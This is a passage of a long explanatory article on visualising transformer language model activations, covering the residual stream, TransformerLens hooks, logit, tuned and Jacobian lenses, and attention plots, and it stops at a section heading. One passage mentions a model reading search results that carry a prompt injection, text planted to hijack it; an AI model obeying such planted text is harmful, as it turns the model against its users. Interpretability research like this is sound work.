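# Visualising the activations of transformer language models: which views help and which are hard to build

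## What a forward pass produces and what there is to look at

Activation visualisation turns the numbers a language model computes while processing a text into something a person can look at, such as a heat map, a scatter plot, a table of words, or a passage with some tokens coloured in. The people who use it mostly work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They need these views most at the start of an investigation, when they have a behaviour to explain but don't know which part of the model produces it.

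A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to output scores. The numbers the model computes during that run are its activations. They change with the text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Everything below concerns what a single forward pass produces.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern practice of visualising activations to 2014 work on image classifiers, in which Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Other researchers then inspected the neurons of recurrent text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. When the transformer arrived, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, researchers could also plot attention weights, which started a long argument over how much such plots explain.

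### One prompt from start to finish

OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but it has all the standard parts, in numbers small enough to count. It is a decoder-only transformer, meaning it processes text from left to right and predicts the next token at every position. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that records activations, runs the model on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat."

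A tokeniser first splits the sentence into seven tokens, and the library adds a start-of-text marker in front, making eight. Each token is an integer, such as 464 for "The", 3797 for " cat" and 13 for the full stop. The leading space is part of the token, so "cat" and " cat" are different vocabulary entries, which matters when someone compares the same word in two places.

GPT-2's embedding matrix has 50,257 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and each row is a vector of 768 numbers. The model looks up the row for each token and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The eight resulting vectors, one per token position, are the first state of the residual stream.

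Twelve layers follow. Each consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward part, the MLP, and neither overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. If a₁ and m₁ stand for what the attention layer and the MLP of layer 1 add at some position, then the state at that position after layer ℓ is

x_ℓ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

This description of a transformer comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Many people call these vectors embeddings at every layer. Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because they believe the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens. A plot that labels the vector at " mat" after eight layers "the vector for mat" can therefore mislead readers.

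The movement of information between positions is the work of the attention heads, 12 in each layer and 144 in all. From the vector at each position a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at each position it may draw on, and divides by 8 (the square root of 64). The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Written out for a current position t and a source position s:

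A(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √64)

output at t = W_O × Σ_s A(t, s) v_s

The table of weights A is the attention pattern. The matrix W_O maps the weighted sum of values back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that two parts of the head are separable. The queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from there. A plot of A therefore shows where the head attends but not what it copies.

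The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. The 3,072 values after the nonlinear step are the neuron activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector on the input side paired with a fixed vector on the output side, which the neuron's value scales before the MLP adds it to the stream.

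The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron a natural unit to plot. The residual stream has no such units, because one could rotate its 768 axes, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model computes. The individual rows in a heat map of its raw coordinates, often the first thing people draw, therefore may not mean anything. Neurons are only somewhat better in practice, since many respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

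That is why researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to represent one recognisable property of the text, and its strength at a token is the projection of the activation onto that direction. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if it predicts the property and changing it affects the model's behaviour. A forward pass does not output features, so researchers must first find the directions, usually by training a second, smaller network.

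GPT-2 normalises the vector from the residual stream each time a layer takes it as input. It subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. The layer therefore works on a different vector from the one in the stream, and a researcher has to choose which to plot. Llama 2 and many other models use a variant of normalisation that skips the subtraction.

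After the twelfth layer, the model normalises each 768-number vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get 50,257 logits, one score for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the full stop, GPT-2 small gives " The" a probability of 11.98% as the next token. In plots, the prediction for what follows a token appears in that token's own column, which takes some getting used to.

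Part of each vocabulary entry's score does not depend on the prompt. In its older interface, TransformerLens by default folds the learned scaling and shift of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights. This leaves the output unchanged but makes visible a constant that is added to each entry's score. The constant is about 7 logits for the comma and for " the", and about −3.8 for the rarest junk tokens. It is 1.3 logits higher for " John" than for " Mary", which by itself makes John 3.7 times as likely as Mary. This difference matters when charting which attention heads favour John over Mary.

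Current models alter some of these parts but keep the same overall structure. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but each still has its own attention pattern. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 have many MLPs in a layer and run only a few of them for each token, so most neurons have no value at a given position.

### What the causal mask means for a picture

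The states of the residual stream form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A cell can depend only on cells in lower layers, at its own position or further left, so it can influence only cells in higher layers, at its own position or further right. The causal mask enforces the left-to-right order by setting the attention weight on every later position to zero.

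When an attention pattern is plotted with the current position as the row and the source as the column, the upper right half is empty because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In every head, the first row contains a single weight of exactly 1, since the first token has nothing else to attend to. Early rows also generally look brighter because the weights in each row add up to one and are divided among fewer sources, with eight in the eighth row compared to a hundred in the hundredth.

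Two prompts that begin alike have the same activations until they diverge. The demo notebook compares two unfinished sentences that both open with "After John and Mary went to the store" and differ in whether Mary or John then hands over some milk. The activations are identical at every token before the giver's name, which is the third name in each sentence, so a difference plot that is nonzero before that name has a bug. For the same reason, the vector at " bank" in "The bank was steep" cannot reflect that the bank is a slope. If the model resolves the ambiguity, it does so at " steep" or after.

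An attention head in layer 6 uses the activations at other positions as they were after layer 5, so a lookup that depends on the result of another lookup needs at least two attention layers. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers. These heads continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

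The grid shows only which effects are possible, such as the first token's effect on the last logit. Most of the methods for tracing and checking exist to test whether those effects actually occur.

### Recording it

Researchers access these numbers with hooks, small functions attached to named places in the model called hook points. During the forward pass, the software gives each function the current activation at its hook point. The function can save a copy or summary and return nothing, which leaves the run unchanged, or it can return a new value, which replaces the activation for the rest of the pass. In the simplest case, a cache, a hook at every point stores the activation it receives.

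The table lists the hook points of one layer and their shapes in GPT-2 small, for a text of n tokens. It uses the older names, which most readers will meet first. Each name refers to the first layer, which the library numbers 0.

| What it is | Shape | Hook name |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | n × 768 | `hook_embed` |
| Position embedding | n × 768 | `hook_pos_embed` |
| Residual stream entering the layer | n × 768 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
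| Standard deviation used in normalisation | n × 1 | `blocks.0.ln1.hook_scale` |
| Queries, keys and values | n × 12 × 64 each | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` |
| Attention scores before softmax | 12 × n × n | `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores` |
| Attention pattern | 12 × n × n | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` |
| Weighted sum of values in each head | n × 12 × 64 | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` |
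| Output of the attention layer | n × 768 | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | n × 768 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_mid` |
| Neurons before the nonlinear function | n × 3,072 | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_pre` |
| Neuron activations | n × 3,072 | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` |
| Output of the MLP | n × 768 | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | n × 768 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` |
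| Logits | n × 50,257 | (the model's output) |

In practice the arrays have one more dimension in front, for the number of texts in the batch. TransformerLens loads more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families, and recording takes a few lines:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")
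logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The cat sat on the mat.")
state = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]   # residual stream after the sixth layer
```

The last name is the newer form of `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists both conventions. Old tutorials load models through `HookedTransformer`, which still works. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, it is deprecated as of version 3.0 and will be removed in the next major version.

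An editing hook takes hardly more code. The demo notebook sets the values of a single head in the first layer to zero while GPT-2 small processes a 33-token sentence, and the model's average prediction error, its loss, rises from 3.999 to 4.117. Hooks stay attached to the model object until something removes them. If a run crashes halfway, an editing hook like this one can remain in place, and every later plot then shows the model with that head's values set to zero.

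### Five million numbers for a hundred tokens

For a text of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, the residual stream has 13 × 100 × 768 = 998,400 values, with one state before the first layer and one after each of the twelve layers. The attention patterns have 12 × 12 × 100 × 100 = 1,440,000 entries, but because of the mask, only 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 entries in each head can be nonzero, or 727,200 in total. The neurons add 12 × 100 × 3,072 = 3,686,400 activations.

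That is 5.4 million numbers, not counting the masked zeros or the queries, keys, values and logits. A full-HD screen has about 2.1 million pixels, so even at one pixel per number, this small model's activations for one paragraph would not fit on it.

The proportions shift with length, because attention grows with the square of the number of tokens and everything else grows in step with it. At 100 tokens there are five neuron values for every unmasked attention weight. At 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, there are 75.6 million attention weights against 37.7 million neuron values. (For large models the sheer storage becomes a problem of its own.)

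The common views show only a small part of the 5.4 million numbers. The attention pattern of one head shows 5,050 of them, less than 0.1 per cent. A scatter plot of one layer's states, with one dot per token, reduces 76,800 numbers to 200 coordinates. Colouring the text by one neuron's activation uses 100 numbers. A table of the most likely word for every state, read off through the unembedding, has 1,300 cells.

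Every view discards nearly all of the activations, and better graphics can't change that, so no view can give a general picture of what happened in the forward pass. If someone looks at the activations without a question in mind, the choice of plotting tool ends up determining which question gets answered. It makes sense to settle on a question first, even a vague one, and then pick the view that keeps the numbers relevant to it.

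### Exploring and confirming

Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who created TransformerLens, groups techniques by the stage of research they serve. Researchers use exploratory techniques to learn about a behaviour that nobody yet understands. Once they have a specific hypothesis about the mechanism, they use confirmatory techniques to try to disprove it, ideally with a result objective enough for other researchers to trust. Nanda treats this as a spectrum and expects good research to switch regularly between the two.

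His examples of exploratory methods are attention patterns and plots of the first two or three principal components (the directions along which a set of activations varies most). Researchers can draw both for any prompt without a hypothesis, which makes them especially useful early on. They are exploratory because they produce a detailed image that a person then has to interpret, and two people can interpret the same image differently. A confirmatory method should end in something closer to a number, such as how much of the behaviour remains when the experimenter disturbs everything that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis.

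A technique can be both exploratory and rigorous. Nanda ranks techniques separately by how strong their evidence is, and he places activation patching near the rigorous end, although people often use it to explore. Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and measures how the output changes. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he applies the distinction to the stages of research. During exploration, the aim is to gain information quickly by visualising the data in many different ways. Testing comes in the next stage, which he calls understanding. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring.

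Exploring activations differs from testing a hypothesis about them more in how the data is used than in the kind of data, as induction heads show. Someone browsing attention patterns may notice a diagonal stripe in one head and guess that the head attends to whatever followed the previous copy of each token. With 144 patterns to browse, some will look meaningful by accident, so the stripe alone is weak evidence. The guess can be tested by giving the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. If the guess is right, the head should attend exactly 49 positions back throughout the second half.

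The demo notebook runs this test on ten such sequences. It reduces 14.4 million attention entries to 144 averages, one per head, and head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely high. The test uses the same attention pattern as before, but the researcher decided what to look for in advance and used random tokens so that the meaning of the text could not explain the result. The test shows where the head attends on repeated text. Finding out whether the model's predictions depend on that head takes an intervention.

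Ferrando and colleagues sort interpretability methods differently, into those that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information a representation holds. A newcomer's first questions include both kinds. "What is represented here?" and "What else triggers it?" are about decoding, and "Where did it come from?" and "Which part matters?" are about location.

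| Early question | Kind of view | What the view leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What is represented here, at this token and layer? | The state read as words through the unembedding (the logit lens and its relatives); the text coloured by features | Whether later layers use what the view shows |
| Where did it come from? | Attention patterns of the heads that add to this position; graphs that trace a feature back to earlier ones | What a head copied, if only its pattern is on display |
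| Which part of the model matters for this output? | Each component's direct contribution to a logit; a heat map of activation patching by layer and token | Whether another component would take over if this one failed |
| What else triggers it? | The passages from a large corpus that most activate a neuron or feature; a map of activations from many texts | What weaker activations respond to, and what the corpus lacks |

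## Reading each layer's state as words

Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools for open models, has a view that turns the residual stream into words. It demonstrates the view with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A Qwen model can answer "eight" without writing down any intermediate steps, but it presumably has to identify the animal as a spider first. In the view, "spiders" is the top word for the model's internal state, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

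The full view is a grid of token positions and layers, in which each cell shows the vocabulary entry that best matches the vector there. For the eight tokens of "The cat sat on the mat.", GPT-2 small's grid has 8 × 13 = 104 words in place of 79,872 numbers. Reading up a column shows how the state at one token changes from layer to layer. Each word in the top row is the model's actual prediction of the next token. Words lower down may be something else, such as an intermediate result that never reaches the output.

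This is a good first view because it works on any prompt and needs no hypothesis. The researcher doesn't have to pick a head or a neuron, or write a second prompt for comparison. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads suspicious search results, and the readout of its middle layers includes words for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, the reviewer says they would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. The reviewer recommends running such a readout early in an investigation and treating the results as some evidence, but not conclusive evidence.

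Every version of the grid ends by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding, but the versions differ in what they do to the vector before that.

### The logit lens

The simplest version does nothing beforehand. The papers on lenses write h_ℓ for the state after layer ℓ, which appeared above as x_ℓ. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the last state of a model with L layers is

h_L = h_ℓ + (a_{ℓ+1} + m_{ℓ+1}) + … + (a_L + m_L),

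and the model's prediction is softmax(W_U norm(h_L)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Leaving out everything that the later layers add gives the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. It needs no training, and at the last layer it reproduces the model's output exactly.

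The logit lens's weak point is its assumption that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this need not be true. A layer can store "spider" along any direction that the next layers can use, because only the last few layers have to line up with the unembedding. The layers in between can still rotate the information or mix it with something else. They cite Belrose and colleagues (2023), who found that the statistics of hidden states differ more when more layers separate them. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens and is unreliable in early layers. On some open models, such as BLOOM and OPT, it fails altogether.

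In GPT-2, part of that favouritism comes from a constant in each token's score, which is high for common tokens. The logit lens adds the same constant at every layer, even when the vector contributes little. A bottom row full of commas and articles is therefore more likely to reflect the constant than the prompt.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair, the tuned lens, which gives each layer its own translation into the final layer's terms:

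tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Training fits the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the lens's readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This works well for finding how early the final prediction can be read from the model's state, but less well for seeing intermediate steps, because the training rewards the lens for predicting the final output. If states that represent Mars usually lead to the answer "red", a lens trained this way does best by showing "red" for those states instead of "Mars".

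Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from b_ℓ. When they removed it, the two readouts became almost identical. Since b_ℓ is the same for every text, almost none of the improvement in those layers comes from the prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also translates each layer's vector with a matrix, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. Gurnee and colleagues compute it from the effects of small changes. Suppose someone nudges the state at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny vector δ. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and, because of attention, can alter the final state at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ the change is approximately linear:

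change in h_{L,t′} ≈ (∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}) δ.

The derivative in brackets is the Jacobian, a table with one row and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream, so 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small. It differs for every prompt and every pair of positions. The J-lens uses the average:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the pretraining data. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

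The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The review's example is the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By the time the model has processed "Jordan", it has already retrieved basketball, along with other facts such as Chicago, though nothing so far indicates that the sport will come up. Here, strengthening the basketball direction at "Jordan" makes the word "basketball" more likely four tokens later. In other texts the same change has other effects, depending on how the text continues. The average keeps the direction's general tendency to make the model output "basketball", whether immediately or later.

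A word therefore ranks high in a J-lens cell when the activation, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce it, though the model may never produce it in the text at hand. Barez and colleagues draw the same contrast, saying that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, whereas the J-lens describes how a state influences outputs.

The reviewer attributes this method's advantage over fitting a map by regression to the small size of the nudge. When a vector represents basketball, a regression learns what tends to follow from it, including associations that later layers compute. An infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger that further computation, so the Jacobian more closely reflects what is already in the vector.

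The average is still crude because it includes many pairs of positions that mostly add noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the Jacobians' magnitude is between nearby positions and at a few special ones, and proposes keeping only the pairs with the largest Jacobians.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the residual stream. On GPT-2 small, 1,000 prompts would require 768,000 backward passes, although software can run them in batches. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and that adding more brought modest gains. The reviewer's group fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 processors. Once the matrix is fitted, each readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

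Implementations also differ in ways that the formula hides. Anthropic's published code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations have unusual statistics, and the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 takes its derivatives at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes adds noise. (Mistakes in such details can produce a plausible-looking lens that reads nothing useful.)

### The grid with pinned words

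A grid of top words shows only the first-ranked word in each cell. It can therefore leave out a concept that ranks third in forty neighbouring cells, which may be more important than a word that ranks first in one. The interface that Anthropic's researchers used for the J-lens lets the user pin words to track their ranks across the grid. The left column has the prompt at the top, then the grid, then a heat map of the same shape showing how high each pinned word ranks in every cell. Hovering over a grid cell brings up more detail. Of the other two columns, one lists the full readout at every layer for a selected position, and the other lists it at every position for a selected layer. Line charts beside these lists plot the rank of each pinned word.

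The demonstration prompt for Sonnet 4.5 is "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model responds only by counting to five. In the grid, the last few layers contain the next token of the count, as expected. In the layers below them, the top-ranked words include "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". Pinning "halfway" and "done" shows that the model tracks its progress through the count.

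The prompt asks for introspection, so the words about introspection may reflect little more than the request, and it would be rash to read "consciousness" as a report of anything. "Halfway" and "done" are better evidence of an intermediate computation because neither occurs in the prompt or the output. But this is a single prompt, and a user normally decides what to pin after looking at the grid.

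A related experiment includes the control that this example lacks. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. When the side task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the readout at the same place changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers. Over many such trials, the target word almost never appeared without the instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore the concept, and most often when the model was told to think about it.

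A word that someone pins because it caught their eye is weak evidence, as is a stripe noticed in an attention pattern, because a 100-token prompt read at 25 layers, with ten words per cell, gives 25,000 words to choose from. The heat map becomes a simple test if the user chooses the word in advance and pins it both on prompts where it should appear and on prompts where it shouldn't.

### How the three lenses compare

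Gurnee and colleagues give layers as percentages of the model's depth. They ran all three lenses on Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt that doesn't name Mars but whose answer is the planet's colour.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Noise | Little that depends on the prompt | Noise |
| About 38–58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| About 62–92% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
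| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

The gap between the J-lens and the logit lens was wider on other prompts. When the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens gave a coherent series of intermediate ideas, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. The tuned lens predicted the next letter of the sequence.

To go beyond individual examples, researchers compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew a word that the model should compute on the way to its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted the word as recovered at k if it ranked among a lens's top k words at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into a score that reaches 1 if the word always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and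 its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets and large on four. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On multi-step questions, removing the hidden word's J-lens direction from the residual stream changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Swapping one hidden word's direction for another's also changed the answer to the matching alternative more often with the J-lens, in all three model sizes they tried.

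The order reverses when the lenses are judged on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, arguing that a lens for intermediate steps shouldn't be good at predicting the final output. Their defence is reasonable given the other two results, but it means that the lenses can only be ranked for a specific purpose.

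The comparison somewhat favours the J-lens because its developers also wrote the prompts and chose hidden words that are single tokens. They still call the logit lens "a very useful tool" and credit it with finding much of the same content in later layers.

### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that is probably much weaker than Sonnet 4.5. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and had to write new test sets to suit Qwen's abilities. Most of the example words in the table come from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a later post that uses similar sets.

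| Test set | Example of a hidden word | J-lens lead over the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5 | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-step facts | "Mars", for the colour of the fourth planet | Modest | Doubtful |
| Association | "fame", for a passage about being photographed in shops | Modest | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
| Other languages | "small", for a Spanish question about the opposite of "grande" | Substantial | Replicated |
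| Typos | "restaurant", for "resturant" | Substantial | Replicated |
| Poetry | "dog", when the next line has to rhyme with "fog" | Substantial | Failed |
| Order of operations | "seven", for (3 + 4) × 2 | Substantial | Failed |

The reviewer counts association as a success because the new test set accepted only one right answer per passage. The result for several-step facts is doubtful because swapping the direction for the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the direction for the hidden word. The lens may be picking up a link in the vocabulary itself, such as the one between France and Paris, without any intermediate step. The two failures could come from errors in the experiment or from Qwen being worse at the tasks. The reviewer concludes that the core claims replicate. That seems fair for the claim that the J-lens can show hidden words in another company's model,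 but two clean successes out of six don't support much confidence about any particular kind of prompt.

In an attempted replication on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens. The experimenter fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences, then used 60 held-out prompts to measure how high each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction at each layer. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2 medium, the experimenter credits the J-lens with doing better at one layer out of 23, but the ranks there were 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is a tie at best.

 

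A coding error is an unlikely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, the program reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements of the effects of small changes to the network. Fitting on 150 sequences didn't help. Skipping more of the early positions improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it was still far behind.

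But recovering the next token is an unfair test of a lens meant to show what the model could output later. On that test, Gurnee and colleagues got the same ordering on Sonnet 4.5 as in the GPT-2 result, but the J-lens did best on Sonnet 4.5 at finding hidden words.

The experimenter also scored both lenses on the tokens one to five places further on, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. This counts more heavily against the J-lens than the next-token result, particularly because the reviewer attributes most of its measured advantage on Sonnet 4.5 to its use of later tokens. Still, the model does not necessarily go on to write a word that it could say in a suitable context, and much of what it does write is commas and articles. When the experimenter removed the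 constant that favours common tokens, the logit lens's median rank for the next token at the lowest layer worsened from 43 to 910. It still did better than the J-lens at every layer, so the constant explains much of the logit lens's apparent accuracy but not its advantage over the J-lens.

A better test would use hidden words that GPT-2 demonstrably computes, which the GPT-2 experiment lacked. A model's small size alone probably doesn't rule out the J-lens. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six kinds of test in a model of 0.8 billion parameters, though scores on two of them were close to zero. On a French prompt about the season after summer, "season" and "summer" came near the top of the J-lens readout, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. For GPT-2, the logit lens is the sensible place to start because it works unusually well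 there and needs no fitting.

### Concepts without a word of their own

All three lenses can only print tokens from the model's vocabulary. Barez and colleagues cite "photoperiodism", which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. The reviewer notes that many models have a separate token for each digit, so a model may well have a direction for twenty-two but no single token for it. Free-text descriptions of activations avoid this restriction but require training more models.

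The model's vocabulary can also make the readouts more informative. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and the reviewer's group noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readouts of ambiguous sentences. One appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", shortly before "song" or "poem" appeared. An English-only vocabulary might have no token for the same state, so the cell would show a less informative one.

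A model can also use a property without its name appearing in the grid. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied one, but "adjective" was absent from the J-lens readouts. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. They estimate that the small set of J-lens directions active at any one time accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

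### Noisy early layers and newer lenses

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers lack content the model could express in words or contain it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't capture.

Results from the R-lens support the latter. It keeps the J-lens formula but changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the network, so that errors build up less over many layers. For instance, it treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant. The model's own computation stays the same. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. At "Jordan", it showed "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Removing R-lens directions also damaged answers more than removing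 J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested, although this check used only 30 questions.

The benefit grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. These examples show that noise at the bottom of a J-lens grid can come from the lens. But they are facts closely tied to the current token, so they aren't evidence that early layers hold the results of longer reasoning.

Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, announced a "J++ Lens" on 15 October 2026 and called it a better Jacobian lens. The name matches a method by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, so this is very likely the same lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it works. The method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the eight results with different weights:

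J_ℓ⁺⁺ = w₁ J_{ℓ,1} + … + w₈ J_{ℓ,8}.

It also changes the backward pass, much as the R-lens does. The result is again one matrix per layer, so reading a cell takes no more compute than before. Clusters whose readouts make no sense get small or negative weights.

Choosing those weights requires labelled examples, which the J-lens does not need. Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights so that the resulting lens reveals a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should reveal "heart". A high score on similar questions therefore partly reflects the fitting, so evidence from other kinds of task should count for more.

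Few newcomers will need to fit a lens themselves. By July 2026 Neuronpedia offered ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's library can load such lens files and display them in a local visualiser, according to the *jacobian lens* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so a researcher can check whether a surprising word in an early layer appears with both lenses.

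## Looking at attention heads

A lens grid can show that "spiders" has appeared at some token, but not how the information got there. If it came from an earlier token, an attention head must have moved it. Attention patterns are therefore a natural second view, though they are easy to misread.

### One head on one prompt

The simplest plot is the matrix introduced earlier, and the pattern in it often gives a first idea of what the head does. A bright main diagonal means each token attends to itself. A stripe just below the diagonal means each token attends to the one before it, and a bright first column means every token attends to the first. The plot works well for a sentence, but at a hundred tokens the labels become too small to read.

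Some tools show attention weights on the text instead of in a matrix. BertViz, which Vig (2019) introduced in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. CircuitsVis, a notebook library that many people use with TransformerLens, lets the user hover over a token to see the earlier tokens shaded by how much that token attends to them. This shows one row of the matrix at a time, which is easier to follow than the full matrix but hides the overall pattern, so it helps to have both views.

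BertViz can also show all heads in a table of thumbnails, 144 of them for GPT-2 small. A third view multiplies a query and a key coordinate by coordinate to show how much each coordinate contributes to the attention score. Vig used it to examine a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. The queries were almost identical for every token except the first, which suggests that the head's attention depends little on the content of the text. But single coordinates call for the same caution here as in the residual stream, because rotating GPT-2's queries and keys together would not change any score.

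A correct description of a head's attention can still suggest the wrong explanation, for example that the head responds to grammar when it mostly responds to position. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Head 11 of layer 4 had the highest share, at 42%, because it attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text, and neighbouring tokens in their Wikipedia sentences are grammatically related 42% of the time.

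### Induction on a repeated sentence

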